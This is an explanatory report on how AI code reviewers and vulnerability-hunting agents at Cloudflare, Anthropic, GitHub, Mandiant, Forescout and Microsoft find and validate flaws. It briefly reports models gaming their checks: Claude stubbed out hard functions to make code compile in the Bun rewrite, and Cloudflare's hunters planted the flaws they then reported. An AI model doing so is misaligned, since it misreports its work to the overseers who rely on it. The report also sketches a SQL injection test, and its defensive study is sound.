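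Voting is risky when reviewers differ widely. Requiring two models to agree would have discarded 100 of Echo's 121 issues, including the six validated ones that only GLM-5.3 found. GitHub's validator can instead check a finding by opening files outside the change. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled the case. Cloudflare goes further when it searches whole codebases by having a different model try to disprove each finding, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*.

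GitHub does not report security flaws separately for any of the three tiers. In August it recommended Balanced's deeper analysis for security-sensitive code, and since June it has offered a separate command, `/security-review`, for security-focused evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). A customer who chooses Max for its higher recall therefore has no published evidence that the tier catches more injection or access-control flaws.

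### A reviewer from another model family

The tiers review code regardless of who wrote it. Another GitHub feature, Rubber Duck, has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review code written by a Claude model, because a model may approve its own mistakes. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* describes the version that GitHub first released as an experiment.

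The reviewer produces a short list of concerns, such as unsupported assumptions, overlooked cases and conflicts with requirements elsewhere in the code, and the writing model then revises its work. Copilot automatically requests a review after the writing model drafts a plan, after it finishes a complex piece of code, and between writing tests and running them. Reviewing the plan can catch an error before it spreads into the code.

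GitHub tested the Rubber Duck reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real codebases. Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus alone. The rise in success rate may be smaller than this figure suggests, because the figure is a share of the gap. On difficult tasks, which involved at least three files and normally 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than without it.

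The code under review was generated, which is rare among these studies, but the test measured whether the finished program worked, not its security. GitHub's examples of what the reviewer caught are also ordinary bugs. In one, a scheduler would have shut down immediately without running any jobs. In another, a loop kept overwriting its results, so a search silently ignored three of its four categories.

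The result is consistent with models from one family sharing a blind spot, but does not prove it. GitHub does not appear to have reported a control in which another Claude model reviewed the code with the same instructions. Without one, the improvement could come from a second review of any kind, or from GPT-5.4 being better than Sonnet at these tasks. In Qiu and Gill's experiment on contest problems, where one Claude model filled every role, adding a plain reviewer did not raise the success rate. That makes the first explanation somewhat less likely, though the tasks were very different.

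Swapping the models would separate these explanations better. Claude and GPT would each write code, and each would review both sets. If GPT were the better reviewer, it would find more flaws than Claude in both sets. If models had trouble spotting their own family's mistakes, each would do relatively better on the other's code. Scoring security flaws separately from other flaws would show whether the same pattern holds for them.

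GitHub has since built this kind of cross-checking into Copilot Fusion, which chooses and combines models automatically. Mynavi News' *GitHub Copilot Fusion一般提供開始、Claude Codeに迫る性能でコストは約半分* (2026) reports that in one of its three modes, one model answers, another checks the answer, and the first revises it. At its highest setting, Fusion scored 60 on an independent coding index, at about half the cost per task of Claude Code running Opus 5.5, which scored 62. But Fusion also saves money by sending easy tasks to a single cheap model, so it is hard to tell from the score how much the checking contributes.

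## Records from AI reviewers deployed on everyday code changes

Cloudflare and Anthropic, like GitHub, have published figures on AI review of changes that their own engineers were trying to merge. These records cover far more code than any controlled test. They show what a review costs and how engineers respond to it, but give much less information about whether the reviewers found the flaws in the code.

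### How Cloudflare assigns reviewers

Cloudflare first gave a single model the whole change and a general prompt to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare then built its system of specialised reviewers. It has not published figures for the first attempt. The new system also added detailed prompts, tools for searching the codebase and a coordinator, so specialisation may account for only part of the improvement.

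Before the reviewers start, software removes files unlikely to be worth reading. These include bundled copies of outside code and lock files, which record the exact versions of the outside packages a project uses. Without the lock files, the reviewers may not notice a change to a package version with a known vulnerability. The software also removes files, other than database migrations, that have a marker near the top suggesting a tool produced them. One of these markers, `eslint-disable`, only turns off an automatic code checker, so a file written by a person or an AI model could contain it and go unreviewed.

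The size of the change then determines which AI reviewers check it. A change of up to 10 lines gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. A change of up to 100 lines gets three reviewers, including one for code quality and one for documentation. A change of more than 100 lines or more than 20 files gets the full set of specialists. Any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as one in an `auth/` folder, also gets the full set, regardless of size.

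Cloudflare names the security reviewer only in the full set, which handled about 60% of reviews in the system's first month. It does not name the third reviewer for mid-sized changes, so between 19% and 40% of reviews ran without a security specialist. The invoice function would probably have been one of them, because it has only eight lines and the file name `invoices.py` does not sound security-related. The rule treats small changes as low-risk, but a missing ownership check is just as dangerous in a small change as in a large one. Still, one general reviewer might well find all three flaws in so little code.

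### From reports to a decision

The security reviewer's instructions limit it to problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous". It should not suggest a different library, or an extra layer of defence where the main one is adequate. The rule against extra defences reduces noise, but it can leave code with only one protection. In the invoice function, converting `limit` to a whole number already prevents injection, so the reviewer would have no reason to recommend a parameterised query as well. If a later fix removed the conversion, nothing else would stop an injection.

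The three severity levels are critical, for a finding that will cause an outage or is exploitable; warning, for a measurable regression or a concrete risk; and suggestion, for an optional improvement. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that are speculative, trivial, false or contrary to the project's conventions. Cloudflare reserves the strongest models it uses, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the coordinator, while the security reviewer uses a cheaper model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strongest models account for just over half of the system's model costs, so merging and judging the findings costs about as much as producing them.

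The coordinator blocks a change if it has any critical finding or puts the live service at risk. If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, the coordinator withdraws any approval it has already given. It approves everything else, including a change with a single warning, because Cloudflare deliberately tilted the rule towards approval. The decision therefore depends heavily on the severity label. If the security reviewer rated the missing ownership check critical, the coordinator would block the invoice function. If the reviewer rated it a warning and found nothing else, the coordinator would approve the change with a comment.

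To override the system, a human reviewer comments "break glass", which forces an approval.

### One month at Cloudflare

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Each merge request was reviewed 2.7 times on average, because engineers pushed fixes that triggered new reviews. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 on average, and 99% cost less than $5. The average ranged from about $0.20 for the smallest changes to $1.68 for changes that got the full set of reviewers. These figures exclude the documentation reviewer and a few others, which run on a model that Cloudflare hosts itself and counts as free.

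The code was probably partly generated and partly human-written. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) reports that 93% of the company's research and development staff had used AI coding tools in the previous 30 days, but neither account separates findings in generated code from findings in human-written code.

The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The percentages in this table follow from Cloudflare's counts.

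| Reviewer | Findings | Critical | Critical or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 0.6% | 36.3% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 0.4% | 34.9% |
| Security | 11,985 | 4.0% | 51.5% |
| Internal engineering rules | 9,654 | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Instructions for AI coding tools | 6,878 | 0.3% | 39.2% |
| Release | 745 | 2.6% | 45.6% |

About 8.6% of the code-quality reviewer's findings were critical (6,460 of 74,898), compared with 4% of the security reviewer's, although Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest proportion. Security does rank first when warnings are counted too. Performance has the lowest share of critical findings and warnings combined, even though Cloudflare says its findings are more severe than average.

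The rows add up to 145,207, which is 13,896 short of the stated total. The missing findings may have come from the general reviewer, which handles the smallest changes and has no row of its own.

The table does not show how many security flaws the system found. A critical finding can be an outage or an exploitable flaw, so some of the 6,460 critical code-quality findings may be security flaws. The counts could also be too high, because the coordinator repeats every unfixed finding at each new review. If every finding appeared in every review of its merge request, the 159,103 findings would represent about 58,000 distinct problems. The true number of distinct problems is probably between those two figures, since engineers fix some problems after the first review.

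Engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests, and this is the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. The low rate is good evidence that the system rarely obstructed engineers enough to make them force a change through, but weaker evidence that its findings were right, because engineers had an easier way to dismiss them. The system treats a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". If the developer disagrees with the finding, the coordinator reads the explanation and either accepts it or argues against it. Cloudflare has not published how often developers gave either kind of reply. The overrides may also include urgent fixes by engineers who didn't dispute the findings.

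Letting the coordinator accept a developer's explanation makes sense, because developers often know things that the code doesn't show. But a confident but mistaken reply could produce the kind of false consensus that Qiu and Gill found between AI agents.

Cloudflare does not consider the system a replacement for human review. It says the reviewers often struggle to judge whether a change fits the wider system's design, because they see the code but not the reasons behind it. They can notice that a change alters how a service answers requests, but can't confirm that every service relying on it has been updated. They can spot where code lacks a lock to stop two operations from interfering with each other, but not every timing problem that could bring a system to a halt. The difficulty with checking other services resembles the Airbnb engineers' finding that reviewers missed attacks passing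 through a long chain of services.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026 after months of internal use, announcing it in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false positives, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, roughly 13 to 21 times Cloudflare's average cost. Without a test of both systems on the same code, it is unclear how many more flaws the more expensive reviews find.

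After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system therefore comments on many changes that would otherwise have passed without discussion. These figures don't measure how many of the comments were correct, and Anthropic had no comparison group. Its code output per engineer had also tripled in a year, so human reviewers may have had less time for each change.

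The reviewers found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per change. They found issues in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. The large changes therefore had more issues in total but fewer for their length, averaging less than 7.5 per thousand lines compared with more than 10 for the small changes. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to criticise. The reviewers may also stop early, like the models in *Beyond Single Bugs*.

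A one-line change to a live service looked routine, but Code Review flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Under Cloudflare's size rule, the change would have gone to a single general reviewer unless its file path suggested it was security-related. In another case, a customer was changing the encryption code in TrueNAS, a storage system, and Code Review found an older bug in nearby code that wiped stored encryption keys at every sync. Cloudflare's security reviewer might not have reported that bug, because it ignores flaws in code that a change doesn't affect.

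Anthropic's documentation says that each agent looks for a different class of issue, but it doesn't list the classes. Nir Zabari, an AI researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, complained about this at the launch. Outsiders can't tell whether any agent handles only security or specialises in access control. By default, the service focuses on correctness.

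Customers can add rules in a file called `REVIEW.md`, which the service gives to every agent as its highest-priority instructions. One of Anthropic's sample rules is to check that database queries cover only the caller's organisation, which closely matches the rule missing from the invoice function. Another requires a finding about how code behaves to cite a specific line, much like the requirement that improved Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic. Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the rules that matter most.

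### Findings that nobody disputed

Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, whereas 24% of the severe findings that Echo tested failed. Anthropic's figure may understate the error rate, because marking a finding takes effort and Anthropic does not say how often engineers did it. For example, if a reviewer produces 1,000 findings and engineers rate only 30 of them, marking 9 as wrong, they have marked 0.9% of all findings as incorrect but 30% of the ones they rated.

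Each comment in the commercial service has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic counts the clicks after the change merges. Its customer dashboard also counts comments closed because a developer addressed the issue. A fix takes more effort than a click, so it is better evidence that somebody took the finding seriously. However, a developer may change harmless code just to clear a comment. GitHub's measure, the share of comments that seem to have prompted a change, has the same problem.

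Later versions require more proof before reporting a finding to the developer. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a deeper review that runs on the company's servers and independently reproduces every finding it reports. It usually takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $5 to $25, and by default it accepts changes of up to 500 files and 8,000 lines. Reproducing flaws should remove many false positives, but Anthropic has not published a precision figure for this version either.

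Anthropic has also changed its internal process. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that each reviewer has a narrow focus, can look up past incidents and must write a proof that its finding is valid. He credits these proofs with giving staff more confidence in the findings. He also says that Claude now reviews and merges some code by itself, while people check a sample of its approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Some codebases still require a human to approve every change. When Code Review launched, people still decided whether to approve changes, so a missed flaw may now matter more than it did when Anthropic collected its published figures.

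Clinton says that several narrow reviewers are much more effective than one with a very long prompt. He argues that they do not share biases and blind spots, that one can catch another's mistakes, and that no reviewer has to spread its effort too thinly. He provides no data for these claims. The first reason is doubtful if all the reviewers are Claude models, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. The third is more plausible, but the Brno thesis found that specialists helped one model and not the other. Cloudflare's record doesn't show whether Clinton is right either, since the company did not compare its seven reviewers with a single well-instructed one.

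### Counting the misses

Neither company has published a count of the flaws its reviewers missed. The closest figure is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes an analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. The analysis found that an automated reviewer reading every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

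The other two-thirds would have got through, but the reviewer's recall across all bugs may be higher than one in three, because the bugs in the analysis had already slipped past the engineers and tests of the time and were probably harder to find than average. But Anthropic doesn't describe how it decided that a finding would have prevented an incident, and a generous judgement would raise the figure. It also gives no count of false positives and doesn't separate security incidents from ordinary failures. Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026 but only a few percent before February 2025, so the incidents may involve code by both people and AI.

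A company that already reviews every change could measure how many flaws its reviewers miss with fairly little extra work. It could trace each newly discovered vulnerability back to the change that introduced it, as the Airbnb engineers did, and look up what the reviewers had reported at the time. Experts could also examine a random sample of approved changes in depth, which would find some flaws that had not yet caused trouble. A third method is to plant flaws. Clinton says Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new reviewers, whose comments need human approval until the reviewers have earned trust, but he doesn't say how many of the changes get through.

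### Two reviewers for each piece of Bun

A large rewrite of Bun comes closer to counting what reviewers missed, and all the new code was generated. Bun runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

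One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied the fixes. Both reviewers had the same task of finding reasons the code would not work, so one model repeated the same kind of review rather than reviewing from different perspectives. They worked in separate sessions because Sumner believes a model that has written code is biased toward getting it accepted. In a three-file trial, the reviewers checked that the Rust code behaved like the original and followed a written translation guide.

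The web version of Bun's post describes a bug the reviewers caught. The new code asked an outside library to close a communication channel, then immediately freed the channel's memory. But the library closes channels slightly later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to take control of a program. The code compiled without errors, but the reviewer, which saw only the changed lines and was instructed to assume they were wrong, correctly explained the sequence.

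Sumner also used the reviewers to enforce standards. At one stage, Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within hours.

By the time Sumner wrote his account in July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. All 19 had passed two reviewers and a test suite with more than a million checks. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true), but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose is left out of the released program, along with any code inside it. One such assertion contained a step that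 kept web pages up to date during development, so that feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users.

This looks like a shared blind spot. The model that wrote the line and the two copies that reviewed it all missed the difference, and a third copy with the same instructions might well have missed it too. A reviewer assigned specifically to find constructs that change meaning between Zig and Rust would have had a better chance of catching it, though Sumner didn't try this.

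Nineteen is a small number for a translation of this size, but it isn't enough to calculate the reviewers' recall, because Sumner doesn't say how many bugs they caught or how many the tests caught after them. Few projects have such favourable conditions. Gergely Orosz points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the method needs an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the codebase well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how it will turn out. The original program also gave the model an exact specification for the new one, and most new code has no such specification.

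None of the regressions that Sumner describes in detail is a security vulnerability. Since the merge, his team has run 11 rounds of AI security review on the Rust code and addressed what each one found. He doesn't report how many flaws each round found. If later rounds were still finding as many new flaws as the first, many would probably remain, while a steady decline would suggest that this reviewer was running out of flaws it could find.

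## How findings are validated in searches of whole codebases

Bun's security reviewers searched a whole program rather than a single change. Such a search can return far more candidate findings than people have time to check. Cloudflare's codebase search system, which is separate from its merge-request reviewer, had produced 20,799 candidates by June 2026. Companies therefore put candidates through a series of checks, usually starting with the ones that take the least work. Cloudflare, Microsoft, the Google-owned security consultancy Mandiant and the security company Forescout have publicly described their checks. All four searched only for security flaws, and none reports results for generated code separately.

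### One injection finding, check by check

Suppose an injection reviewer searches the billing website's whole codebase and reports the `title` flaw in the invoice function. The reviewer explains that a logged-in customer can read every invoice in the database by entering a title that contains a quotation mark, and cites the lines in `invoices.py` that build and run the query.

A program that doesn't use AI first checks whether the cited file and lines exist. This takes a fraction of a second and catches findings about nonexistent code that the reviewer made up, but it can't catch false claims about real code. For example, a finding that `account_id` allows injection would pass because the cited line exists, even though the website has already converted `account_id` to a whole number.

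The next check is whether user input can reach the code. A model or a static analysis tool follows `title` from the web address to the database command and looks for anything along the way that would make it safe. This should eliminate the `account_id` finding and findings in code that never runs. A false finding can still get through if the trace misses a filter in another file. A real flaw can also be dropped if the input passes through a second codebase or a settings file that the trace doesn't cover.

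A separate model then tries to disprove the claim by looking for reasons the attack would fail and checking who the attacker would be and what they would gain. The claim about `title` holds up because an ordinary customer could get strangers' invoices. A claim that someone with the database password can read the database would be rejected, because that person already has access. But this model may make the same mistakes as the reviewer and let a false finding through. It may also reject a real flaw because of a bad argument, such as that `login_required` protects the page.

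If the finding has not been rejected, a proof of concept runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no harm. A script starts a copy of the website with made-up invoices for accounts 7 and 8, logs in as the owner of account 7, and requests that account's invoices with the title `' OR 1=1 --` and a limit of 10. If account 8's invoices come back as well, the injection works.

Small mistakes in the script can reverse the result. If it leaves `limit` blank, the request crashes before the query runs, and the validator may wrongly conclude that the injection fails. If the script counts any server error as a success, the same crash will seem to confirm an injection that never happened. Running the script again after the fix helps catch such mistakes. With a parameterised query, the database looks for an invoice whose title is literally `' OR 1=1 --` and returns nothing.

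A working proof of concept rules out most claims that only sounded right, but it doesn't show that the live website behaves like the copy. A person therefore repeats the attack and looks for anything the sandbox left out. For example, a firewall might block the request on the live site, or the company might have meant the data to be public. This last check is usually the most reliable, but it covers only findings that passed the earlier checks, so the person would never see the `title` finding if one of those checks threw it out.

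### One hunter for each class of attack

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that uses most of these checks. It began as about 450 lines of instructions for auditing one codebase in a single session. Cloudflare estimates that one run of this early version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and that the bugs it found tended to be simpler. Several runs will also miss some flaws, so a single run must have found less than half of all the flaws in the code.

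In long sessions, the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) after about an hour and lost track of bugs it had found earlier. After a crash, the audit had to start again. Cloudflare therefore split the audit into many short tasks and saved every result in a database. Within about six weeks, the system could cover 128 codebases.

Three agents first map the codebase and write a threat model, which sets out who might attack the software and how. Reviewers, which Cloudflare calls hunters, then each search the code for one class of attack. The roughly ten standard classes include injection, memory corruption and attacks that measure how long an operation takes. The mapping agents can add others to suit the codebase. For the billing website, they might add a class for customers reading one another's records.

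Hunters can compile and run pieces of the code in a sandbox, which Cloudflare says improved their findings more than anything else. A hunter that finds something suspicious outside its own class of flaw can start another hunter to investigate, and about 9% of all tasks begin this way. This is a sensible way to address a weakness of narrow perspectives, because an injection hunter that found the missing ownership check could pass it on instead of ignoring it.

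In Cloudflare's system, a hunter must state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it files a finding. A conventional program then confirms that the cited files exist and that the proposed test and fix are at least valid code. Next, a validator running in a fresh session tries to disprove the finding. The validator cannot file findings of its own, so it cannot add unchecked claims. Cloudflare separates the two jobs because it expects a hunter that judges its own work to approve all of it.

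Each confirmed finding needs a proof of concept that runs on the original code. Cloudflare added this rule because models would edit the source code until an attack worked and then report the flaw they had created. On the invoice function, for example, a model could delete the conversion of `limit` to a whole number and then report that `limit` allows injection. Models also wrote tests that didn't demonstrate a flaw, such as one showing only that a function for running commands runs commands.

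Cloudflare says it treats a finding without a working proof as fake, but it seems a little more lenient in practice, since its records have a category for plausible findings that a person still has to reproduce. When a proof needs equipment the agents don't have, they can request it on a shared wish list. They have done so 25,472 times, in one case to ask for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to finish a proof.

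### A different model for the second system

The hunters and the validator that tries to disprove their findings use the same model, so they may well share blind spots. Findings that pass go to a separate system that uses a different model to merge duplicates, judge how much each flaw matters and draft fixes. This second model should catch more mistakes than another session of the first would, but it is probably not the unbiased third party Cloudflare describes, because models from different developers also tend to make some of the same errors.

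Merging the second system's 13,841 findings by comparing every pair would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary code therefore makes a short list of similar findings, based on details such as their files and functions, and a model decides whether one fix would resolve several of them. This would keep the invoice function's injection and ownership findings separate, whereas matching by line number would merge them.

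Another agent checks that the flaw is still in the latest code and reads internal documents, tickets and settings to judge whether an attacker could reach it on the live service. It separates flaws that an attacker could exploit now from real flaws that are currently out of reach. The fixing agent then applies a patch and runs the test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A person must review the patch before it is merged.

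These are Cloudflare's counts up to the time of its article:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the hunters | 20,799 |
| Passed validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or in the wrong codebase | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 58% of the candidates passed validation. The other 42% included duplicates, findings that needed reproduction by hand and findings that Cloudflare dealt with elsewhere, so not all of them were false. Engineers received 7,245 findings, but Cloudflare does not report how many they agreed with. Precision could therefore be high, but it can't be calculated from these counts.

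The validators' rejection rate fell over time from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare credits the mapping stage, which now gives hunters better information about the codebase. That is plausible, but the rate would also fall if the validators had become less strict. Cloudflare could test these explanations by having people examine a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected findings.

Cloudflare doesn't claim a recall figure, but it checks whether repeated runs find new bugs, and they still do. It also reruns any hunter that reports nothing, since an empty report may mean that something crashed. For example, an error message from the model's provider can look like a finished task. Rerunning protects recall, but when the code is clean, it also gives the hunter another chance to report a flaw that doesn't exist.

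A full scan of a complex codebase takes hours, and the longest took just over 14. Cloudflare therefore runs these scans periodically and uses cheaper systems to check individual changes.

### What a second validator adds

The benefit of using two validators depends heavily on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a search returns 300 candidate findings, of which 100 are real, and the first validator passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 90 real findings and 40 false ones. Precision rises from 33% to 69%, but the validator rejects ten real flaws.

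A second, equally accurate validator could then check the remaining 130 findings. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first validator's, it passes 81 of the 90 real findings and 8 of the 40 false ones. Precision rises to 91%, but the two validators together have rejected 19 of the original 100 real flaws. If the second validator makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 130 findings and precision does not change.

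| Validation | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| One validator | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 8 | 91% |
| Two with identical mistakes | 90 | 40 | 69% |

Two real validators would probably fall between the last two rows. If the second repeated the first's verdict on a random half of the candidates and judged the rest independently, precision would be about 78%. This is the argument for using a different model as the second validator, as Cloudflare does, provided that model is also reasonably accurate.

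The share of candidates that are real matters just as much. If only 20 of the 300 were real, one validator would leave 18 real findings and 56 false ones, for a precision of 24%. Two validators with unrelated mistakes would raise it only to 59%. The same validators can therefore be much less precise on code with few flaws than on code with many. A team that finds most of its codebase's flaws in an initial search can expect lower precision in later ones.

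To lose fewer real flaws, both validators could judge all 300 candidates, and a person could check the ones on which they disagree. In the original example, where the validators' mistakes are unrelated, both pass 89 candidates and both reject 129, only one of which is real. They disagree on the other 82. By checking those, the person can recover 18 of the 19 real flaws that would have been lost by using the two validators in a row. The person would read four or five findings for each flaw recovered, which seems worthwhile for code that handles payments or passwords.

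### Mandiant's access-control and data-flow agents

Mandiant uses several validators at once. Google's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes Mandiant's Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH), which Mandiant consultants had been using for ten months when the article appeared. They use it in planned reviews and in emergencies where attackers have stolen a company's source code and may already be searching it for flaws.

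AVDH also starts with a threat model, but a consultant has to approve it before the search continues. This approval is useful because a mistake in the threat model would affect every later stage. For instance, if the threat model wrongly listed the invoice page as open only to staff, later agents might dismiss the missing ownership check as harmless.

A small, cheap model then reads every file in scope and lists the entry points, the places where outside data enters the program, such as the address that serves invoices. For each entry point, another agent gathers related code from elsewhere, such as permission checks and filters, and decides which of two specialists should examine it.

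The access-control agent checks who can reach the entry point and whether the program checks the right person's permission. The data-flow agent traces whether user input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command. The invoice function needs both agents, the first to find the ownership flaw and the second to find the `title` flaw. If the agent that gathers the code sent the function only to the data-flow agent, the ownership flaw would probably go unreported, however good the validators were.

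Both specialists are supposed to suggest many possible flaws and do little checking. A filter, which the consultant can adjust, removes low-confidence suggestions. Several validators then assess each remaining suggestion. A synthesiser reads their verdicts and reasons, then marks the finding as confirmed, disproven or outside the threat model.

The validators run at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, in the hope that they will raise different objections. The synthesiser considers their reasons, so it doesn't have to follow the majority. If four validators accepted the false `account_id` finding and one pointed out that the value is always a whole number, the synthesiser could still reject the finding. But if the validators all run on one model, they may still make the same mistakes, and Google does not report how often this happens.

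Finally, a consultant reproduces each confirmed finding against running software and discards it if the attack fails. Mandiant advises other companies to keep this manual step.

In one case involving stolen code, AVDH found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, and Mandiant counts all of them as true positives. In total, AVDH has searched tens of millions of lines of code and produced tens of thousands of findings. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that 12 flaws in public software had been added to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and that another dozen were going through disclosure.

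These yields are good evidence that AVDH finds serious flaws, but they don't give its precision or recall. Mandiant has not said how many findings its consultants discarded. Comparing 12 catalogue entries with tens of thousands of findings would be misleading, because flaws in a client's private software don't normally receive an entry.

Mandiant tests AVDH internally by planting flaws in codebases it wrote itself, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Its consultants confirm that each planted flaw is exploitable. One agent matches AVDH's findings against the list of planted flaws, and another decides whether any extra findings are real, since even a purpose-built codebase can contain flaws that nobody planted. A person then checks the agents' grading. The design is strong, and the results would be more informative than the yields if Mandiant published them.

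### Ninety hours on ten networking stacks

Unlike Mandiant, Forescout has published its counts. Its researchers searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network, for flaws that could affect equipment such as building controllers and medical devices. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (2026) reports the results. Seven of the stacks were also part of an investigation in 2020 and 2021, so people presumably wrote most of the code.

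Forescout started with static analysis, which Cloudflare's hunters also had available but did not use for a month. The researchers used records from earlier investigations to help write 32 scanning rules, which flagged suspicious patterns such as copying more data than a block of memory can hold. Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flagged pattern. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers intervened where necessary.

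The search produced 362 findings, or 312 after duplicates were removed. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312, of which 66 were new. The confirmed share, just under a third, is close to the proportion in the 300-candidate example. Precision may have been somewhat higher, since some unconfirmed findings could still be real.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* describes the 80 hours as manual work. If so, a model that searched twice as fast would have saved only five of the 90 hours, while a validator that correctly removed half of the false candidates might have saved far more.

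This also changes the cost of a finding. Forescout reports a cost of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 bill for the automated inspection divided by all 362 initial findings. Dividing the same bill by the 99 confirmed flaws gives about $9.40 each, or between $12 and $23 including the estimated cost of the models used in testing. None of these figures includes the researchers' time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 80 hours would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models.

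The comparison with nine months of manual analysis in the earlier project is also rough. That project covered 14 stacks instead of ten, and the 90 hours exclude the time Forescout spent building its system. The time saved is probably still large, even if it is less than the difference between the two figures.

Forescout also tested whether the system could rediscover 82 known flaws, and it found 33 (40%). That rate may be inflated, because some of the scanning rules could have come from the same investigations that uncovered those flaws. The system did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic and worse on flaws in logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker could predict.

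### Flaws that are hard to prove

The proof of concept may be one explanation for that pattern. A memory error often crashes the program, so a test can detect it without any information about what the program is for. A missing ownership check doesn't cause a crash, so somebody must first supply the test with the website's rule about who may see which invoices.

Some teams nevertheless want a working proof of every finding. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) is by the engineer who added the code containing OpenBSD's well-known flaw in 1998. His system uses a model to suggest flaws from the source code, then runs the code to test them. He treats anything that hasn't passed such a test as noise.

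Figures from the product-security company Finite State suggest how many findings this rule could discard. In six months of work on firmware, the software built into devices, its researchers had 802 possible command-injection and code-injection flaws left after an initial triage. They produced a working proof for 68, or 8.5%. They ran the firmware on a computer that imitated the device, and such emulation can't always reproduce the hardware or conditions an attack needs. So although many of the other 734 findings may be false, the lack of a working proof doesn't show that they are. A team might reasonably send the 68 to be fixed at once and keep the others at a lower priority.

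A proof that one function has a bug doesn't always show that the whole program is vulnerable. A hunter can copy out the function and crash it with bad data, but the full program may filter that data before the function receives it. The strongest proof is an attack on the whole program, carried out as an outsider would, but this is also the hardest kind to build.

### More than 100 agents at Microsoft

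*Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that Microsoft uses on Windows and other products. Some agents search for flaws, others debate whether each finding is real, and others try to prove the flaw exists by building an input that triggers it.

The agents in the debate also have assigned roles. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, the company's head of security research, explains that one agent argues as the software's developer and another as an attacker. He noticed that developers often respond to a report by saying that the behaviour is intentional and documented, so the developer agent makes that argument. The attacker agent argues that the behaviour is still dangerous. If they can't agree, MDASH lowers its confidence in the finding, and the later stages put more effort into checking it. This is safer than dropping the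 finding, for the same reason that it helps to have a person review cases where two validators disagree.

Building a proof can require specialist knowledge. In one of Microsoft's tests, the target was the Windows component that manages a type of log file. An attack on it needs a log file with exactly the right internal structure, so Microsoft wrote an add-on to build such files. Microsoft credits the add-on with part of the system's success on that component. Without one, the same model might find the same flaws but fail to prove them.

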